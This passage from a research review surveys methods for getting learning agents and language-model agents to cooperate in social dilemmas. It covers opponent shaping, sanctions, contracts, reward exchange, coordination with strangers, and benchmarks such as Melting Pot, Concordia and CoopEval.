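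Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and PPO, and the table uses the better result they reported for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but with PPO the two scored about the same, −1.03 and −1.02. Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate under a schedule that trained them first against naive learners and then gradually against each other. In these small games, M-FOS had access to the other agent's current policy. In the more complex Coin Game it had access only to past play, and still scored 44 against a PPO learner's −25.

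Later work has tried to reach cooperation with simpler methods. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for higher derivatives and used sequence models, which can detect the other agent's learning from a long history of play. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method further by using ordinary reinforcement learning. Its agents spent half their episodes playing another learner and half playing fixed strategies drawn at random, and had to work out which they were facing from the moves alone. They learned to cooperate in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but ended up defecting if the researchers told them whom they were playing or removed the fixed strategies.

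Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages. Agents trained only against the fixed strategies learned to adapt to an opponent within an episode. A new agent trained against one of these adapters learned to extort it, taking the larger share while still leaving the adapter a reason to cooperate. When two extortioners trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating. The result comes from one simple game, and it depends on someone supplying the varied opponents.

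Shaping also works on language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small, two-billion-parameter models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive models settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each per round. A shaper that saw a running count of past outcomes, and updated only after its partner had updated several times, earned 3.96 and left its partner with 0.10. The partner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper brought about mutual cooperation in this game only when the researchers changed its payoffs so that this outcome gave it the highest payoff, which is a remedy from the first family. In Stag Hunt, where the players' interests are closer, it did so without that change.

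*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging. It found that ordinary multi-agent training made models from several families greedy, but training with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment produced models that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors, even against agents trained to exploit them.

These experiments suggest that shaping leads to cooperation when both agents can do it, and often to exploitation when only one can. Shaping also requires some access to the other agent's learning, if only by playing with it while it is still updating. Shaping doesn't work on an agent that has stopped learning, though such an agent can still respond to reciprocity.

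### Reputation and norms

A group can also punish defectors together. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn what to punish from watching others. As Du and colleagues describe the model, it works as follows:

1. Agents can zap each other with a beam that costs the target some reward.
2. Whenever one agent has another in range, everyone learns whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval of what the target had been doing, and holding fire counts as approval.
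3. Each agent trains a classifier on this public record to predict which behaviour the group disapproves of.
4. Each agent gets an extra reward for punishing in line with its own classifier's predictions.

Once a few agents punish the same behaviour, the classifiers learn the pattern and more agents join in, until the behaviour is no longer worth continuing. Du and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn a new town's customs this way, from other drivers' honking.

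These steps don't ensure that the norm is a good one, because agents get the extra reward for agreeing with the group, whatever it punishes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of more than 2 on anyone who defects makes cooperation the best reply to either move. The same fine on anyone who cooperates would entrench defection, and the group would enforce it just as willingly. Drivers who honk at anyone slowing for an amber light would teach the self-driving cars to speed up. Vinitsky and colleagues call the norms "potentially beneficial" and investigate when they help. Chance may play a large part, since a few early punishments could decide which norm takes hold.

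This family assumes that agents can tell who did what. Du and colleagues cite a study by McKee and others in which people playing Cleanup cooperated when they could identify one another and track reputations, but not when they were anonymous. Learning agents rewarded for keeping their contributions close to the group's average showed the same pattern.

### Contracts and reward exchange

Contracts make promises binding. In an early version, two agents each propose a joint action, and if the proposals match, both must carry it out. Christoffersen and others (2023) added payments that depend on behaviour. In Cleanup, for example, one agent could offer to pay another to clean the river while the first picks apples.

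Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 2 = 3, the same as cooperating, and the exploited cooperator gets 2, more than the 1 it would get by also defecting. With a slightly larger payment, cooperating is strictly better whatever the other player does. Both players have reason to sign, since they expect 3 each with the contract and 1 without it, and neither has to pay the other if both cooperate.

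Reward exchange doesn't require anyone to define good behaviour. Each agent keeps a share s of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others:

U_i = s·r_i + (1−s)/(n−1) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

| Share kept | Exploiting a cooperator | Cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each player still gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. Fear disappears when each player keeps at most 80% of its own reward, and greed disappears when each keeps at most 60%. At 60% or less, both are gone and cooperation is a best reply to either move, whereas guilt could remove only greed.

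At 60%, the payoffs are the same as under the contract. They are also the same as under altruism with a weight of 0.8 on the group's average, so the survey's first and fourth families can produce identical incentives. Altruism needs a designer to set preferences, while selfish agents could agree to an exchange for their own benefit. Someone then has to enforce the exchange. Without enforcement it is another dilemma, because an agent would do better still by receiving the others' shares and keeping all of its own reward.

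Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange in the nine games of SocialJax. They describe each arrangement by the ratio of what an agent gains when another agent earns a reward to what it gains when it earns the same reward itself. The ratio is 0 if agents keep everything they earn and 1 if all share a common reward. With seven agents, as in the example code for Clean Up (SocialJax's version of Cleanup), a ratio of 0.5 means that each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the others. The table shows mean returns and standard deviations.

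| Ratio | Clean Up | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual rewards) | 0 ± 0 | 105 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 | 184 ± 27 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 | 299 ± 25 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 | 342 ± 65 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 ± 90 | 505 ± 18 |

With individual rewards in Clean Up, too few agents clean, and no apples grow. A common reward removes the conflict of interest, but agents earned nearly twice as much at a ratio of 0.5 (1,780 compared with 970). The spreads are wide enough to leave the best ratio uncertain, but the gap between these two results is more than twice the larger of their spreads.

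This result connects the survey's two halves, because a common reward turns a social dilemma into a team problem, in which agents have difficulty telling who earned what. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes this easier. In their experiments, agents cleaned about as many river tiles under the common reward (110) as at the best ratio (107), so the lower return under the common reward probably reflects poor apple-picking, not a shortage of cleaning. Team methods do not reliably solve the problem either. MAPPO agents cleaned 134 tiles, but VDN agents cleaned only 14, hardly more than the 9 cleaned by selfish learners.

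The counterexample is Gift Refinement, where the common reward was clearly best. An agent can use a token for a reward of 1 or give it away, in which case the recipient gets three tokens, and a second gift triples them again. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to an especially strong temptation to free-ride, but this is probably not the whole explanation. An agent that gives away a token loses 1 and gains three times the ratio when the recipient uses the new tokens, so giving should increase its reward at any ratio above a third. Yet at 0.5 and 0.75 the agents fell far short of the common reward's return. They may have struggled to learn the benefit of giving because using a token brings a reward at once, while a gift brings one only after another agent has used the tokens.

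## Measuring cooperation, among strangers and among language models

Most of the results for mixed-motive games so far use the collective return, which is the sum of the agents' rewards. That is enough to evaluate a team with a shared reward, but when agents have separate rewards, very different outcomes can add up to the same total. Du and colleagues therefore describe two further measures that several papers report alongside the collective return.

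### Sustainability and equality

Sustainability measures how late in the episode rewards arrive. Researchers average the time steps at which each agent earned a reward, then average the results across agents. If the players in Harvest strip the orchard in the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, sustainability is about 50. If they pick steadily to the end, it is about 500. The measure does not reflect how much anyone earns, so a group in which each member picks one apple, at step 900, scores 900. It is therefore informative only alongside the collective return.

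Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For N agents with rewards R_1 to R_N, it is

E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N · Σ_i R_i).

Rewards of 10 and 0 have the same sum as rewards of 5 and 5, but a different equality score. For 10 and 0, the differences, counted in both directions, add up to 20 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40, so equality is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. For 5 and 5, it is 1. The lowest possible score depends on the size of the group, because equality is 1/N when one of N agents takes everything. The minimum is therefore 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten. The formula also breaks down when rewards are negative, which can happen when agents fine each other. For example, rewards of 10 and −8 give an equality of −3.5, which has no obvious meaning.

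Du and colleagues object that most other measures of mixed-motive agents fit only one game or one method. Researchers using Cleanup count the waste that agents clear, and those studying gift-giving count gifts. Such counts can't be used to compare methods across games, and some are misleading even in their own game, since a group that did nothing but clean would clear the most waste and pick no apples. Du and colleagues also object that most of the test environments are toy worlds, usually small grids, while team research at least has StarCraft and realistic football. They suggest testing mixed-motive agents in driving and robotics, where good simulators already exist.

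Later benchmarks have partly addressed the first complaint and barely addressed the second. SocialJax runs at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot, an older suite described below, but it is still a set of grid worlds with a separate measure for each game. Two benchmarks for language models, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and one by Willis and colleagues, put the payoffs of different games on a common scale where 0 is bad and 1 is good. This makes the games comparable, but it still measures only payoff, not timing or fairness. The games in these two benchmarks are also simpler than the grid worlds, because players just choose from a short list of moves.

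### Partners who have never met

Agents that train together can settle on private conventions that fail with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play, where one learner controls both players, settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from one another, so two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which they could each pick out by its different value.

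Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, finds that lever by changing the training objective. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the team's expected return when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In practice, each player sees its own random shuffle of the labels in every training game. An agent that has settled on "lever 3" then finds its partner pulling any of the nine equivalent levers, and scores 0.11 in training as it would with a stranger. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling, so choosing it always scores 0.9.

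The team then tried other-play in Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards. Shuffling the colours leaves the game unchanged, so each agent trained with its own shuffle. Some agents had the extra task of predicting whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained partner |
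|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if you read only the first column. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play removed most such misunderstandings with almost no drawback, though the prediction task alone did at least as well. Agents could still give a secret meaning to colour hints in general, which shuffling the colours does not disrupt. Other-play also needs someone to specify the game's symmetries in advance.

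However, partners trained by the same method are not complete strangers. A leading self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. The club members each played one game with that bot and one with the best other-play bot, and they averaged 15.75 with the latter.

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, researchers first train a pool of agents by self-play and save copies at several stages of their learning. They then train a new agent to do well with every agent in the pool, which teaches it to watch what its partner does and respond. But the pool limits what the new agent can learn. In the lever game, fully trained members of the pool would all pull 1-point levers, so the new agent would never find a partner that pulls the 0.9 lever. Hu and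 colleagues reported that training a population of agents did not produce good partners in Hanabi either.

Variety in partners also does nothing to prepare an agent for a new environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup. Agents trained in one kitchen by fictitious co-play, or by a newer method called E3T, scored 0 in all 100 unfamiliar kitchens. They had learned sequences of moves, such as walking to the third square from the left, that did not work when the onions were in a different place.

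Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent by plain self-play, but in kitchens that a program generated at random from about 10¹⁷ possibilities. The agent learned to work in new kitchens and with new partners, although it had only played with itself. This is probably because a convention tied to a particular square stops working when the layout changes, so the agent has to rely on habits that make sense in any kitchen, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. Other-play is based on a similar idea.

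In a study with 80 people and two kitchens, this broadly trained agent scored higher than agents trained by fictitious co-play, although it had not trained in those kitchens. E3T, which had, scored highest. But participants rated the broadly trained agent higher for adapting to them and found it less frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. The highest-scoring agent can therefore differ from the one that is easiest to work with, which is a practical reason to use more measures, as the survey requests.

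### Residents and visitors

All of these partners wanted the same thing. When motives are mixed, a stranger may be following an unfamiliar convention or looking for someone to exploit, and an agent has to tell which. Melting Pot, which Leibo and others introduced in 2021, tests for this. Designers train their agents in a game for as long as they like, and testers then put those agents into the same game with background agents they have never encountered.

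The test has two forms. In the first, the agents under test are residents, the majority in a group that a few strangers join. In Cleanup, for example, they would have to keep the river clean even if the strangers only picked apples. In the second, they are visitors, a minority that must fit in with whatever the others already do, such as taking turns to clean. An agent that has learned one fixed habit may pass the first form and fail the second.

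The expanded version has more than 50 games and more than 250 tests, each pairing a game with a background population. Designers can add a test by training new background agents, without building a new game. But every score depends on which strangers the designers chose, so a good score shows that an agent copes with those strangers and only suggests that it would cope with others.

### The Concordia contest

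Du and colleagues discussed LLM agents, whose decisions or strategies come from a large language model, in a single paragraph. They wrote that the potential for studying cooperation among such agents was probably substantial but "not fully understood". At the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference, Leibo helped run a contest that adapted Melting Pot's design to language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

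The agents acted by writing what they wanted to do, and a program called the game master decided what happened. There were five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub when each has a favourite;
- merchants haggling over prices;
- workers deciding whether to strike;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

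Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden ones, as residents in some and visitors in others. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed only on the code around it, such as memory and planning. Scores reflected how far the players in a scenario cooperated, from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best).

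The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426, and only five did clearly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the rational one in scenarios that required persuasion.

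We can learn more from the contest about how to test such agents than about what language models can do. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to them. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply, and it was far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

### Mechanisms for language models

Stronger models do not cooperate more by default. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four dilemmas with two or three players, and told each model to maximise its own points. When each game lasted a single round, the newer models nearly always defected, as game theory predicts for players with that goal. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most games.

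The researchers then added mechanisms, most of which resemble the survey's remedies. With repetition, the same players faced each other again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. With reputation, players had a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's past moves. One version also showed them the moves of the partner's earlier partners. With contracts, players could agree on conditional payments, as in the survey.

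Mediation, which is outside the survey's four families, lets players hand their moves to a mediator whose plan is public. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, a player facing someone who has delegated gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. Delegating to this mediator is never worse than defecting directly, so a selfish player has no reason to refuse.

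In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated users gradually moved to the models that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this average for reputation.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
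| Reputation, partners' own moves only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, as long as further rounds are likely enough in the mechanisms that rely on them. Universal defection is also stable under each one, so the differences in the table come from how the models responded to the mechanisms. The margins of error are too wide to settle the order of the top three, but reputation was clearly weaker than contracts. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. People playing Cleanup did cooperate when they could track reputations, so the models may lack a habit that people have.

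Contracts and mediation had an advantage because each model proposed a contract or a mediator and the group then voted, so one good proposal was often enough for everyone. The experiment also enforced every contract automatically and supplied a mediator that always kept to its plan. Outside the experiment, agents would need some institution to do the same.

### From pairs to hundreds

Three of the survey's authors have studied what happens when people choose their agents by how well they perform. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and turned these into code. Most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 a round against its cooperative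 strategies, less than the 3.00 the cooperative strategies earned against each other.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and three styles of prompt. In each simulation, successful players replaced others until one type remained. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The neutral type won most often in the other two, and in most cases it played much like the cooperative type. Cooperation was less secure when two thirds of the players started as aggressive and one move in ten went wrong at random. The aggressive type then won 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected if the strategies made no difference.

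In 2026, Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to groups, and the results were much worse. They used three games:

- the public goods game, with the pot doubled as before;
- a collective risk game, in which everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who does not contribute keeps 1;
- a common pool game, in which players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

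Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies for every combination of game and attitude (collective or selfish). The team then simulated 512 users, each choosing one model and one attitude. In every generation, each user compared payoffs with a random other user and might copy that user's choice. The chance of copying was 50% if their payoffs were equal and at most 73% if the other user's was higher. This favoured higher payoffs only slightly in each generation, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations. The table shows the final populations. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible in the game (0%) to the highest (100%).

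| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% for collective risk is no better than the other results for large groups. The lowest total in that game comes when the group falls one contributor short, so universal defection in a group of 64 would score about 24%.

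Willis and colleagues attribute the better results of small groups to selection between groups. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, and its members will do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never be all collective. The payoffs probably matter as well. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the larger group also faces a harsher dilemma.

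The strategies could react to how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to which ones. Players could not communicate, and no strategy could change during a game. To save money, the models were small and ran at low reasoning effort. These conditions remove most of what sustains cooperation in other experiments. A strategy can punish a defector directly in a pair, but in an anonymous group it can only punish everyone. This difference may be enough to explain why Zúñiga Bolívar's results look more hopeful. It also makes the findings compatible with CoopEval, where agents did badly without a mechanism and well with one, though CoopEval did not test contracts among 64 players.

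Newer results agree in part. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, cite a study by Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. In their own experiment, five models played a collective risk game directly, in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units, and the group had to contribute 120 in total or risk losing everything its members had kept. When the whole population was a single group, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 with groups drawn at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk was moderate or high. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512, so their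 seemingly opposite findings are not directly comparable.

Their experiment also shows that a measure of cooperation can easily mislead. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and the money could help nobody. Across all levels of risk, groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 reached the target in every game. But the Gemini players kept an average of 20 units each, while the Grok players, who continued to contribute after the target was met, kept 5.
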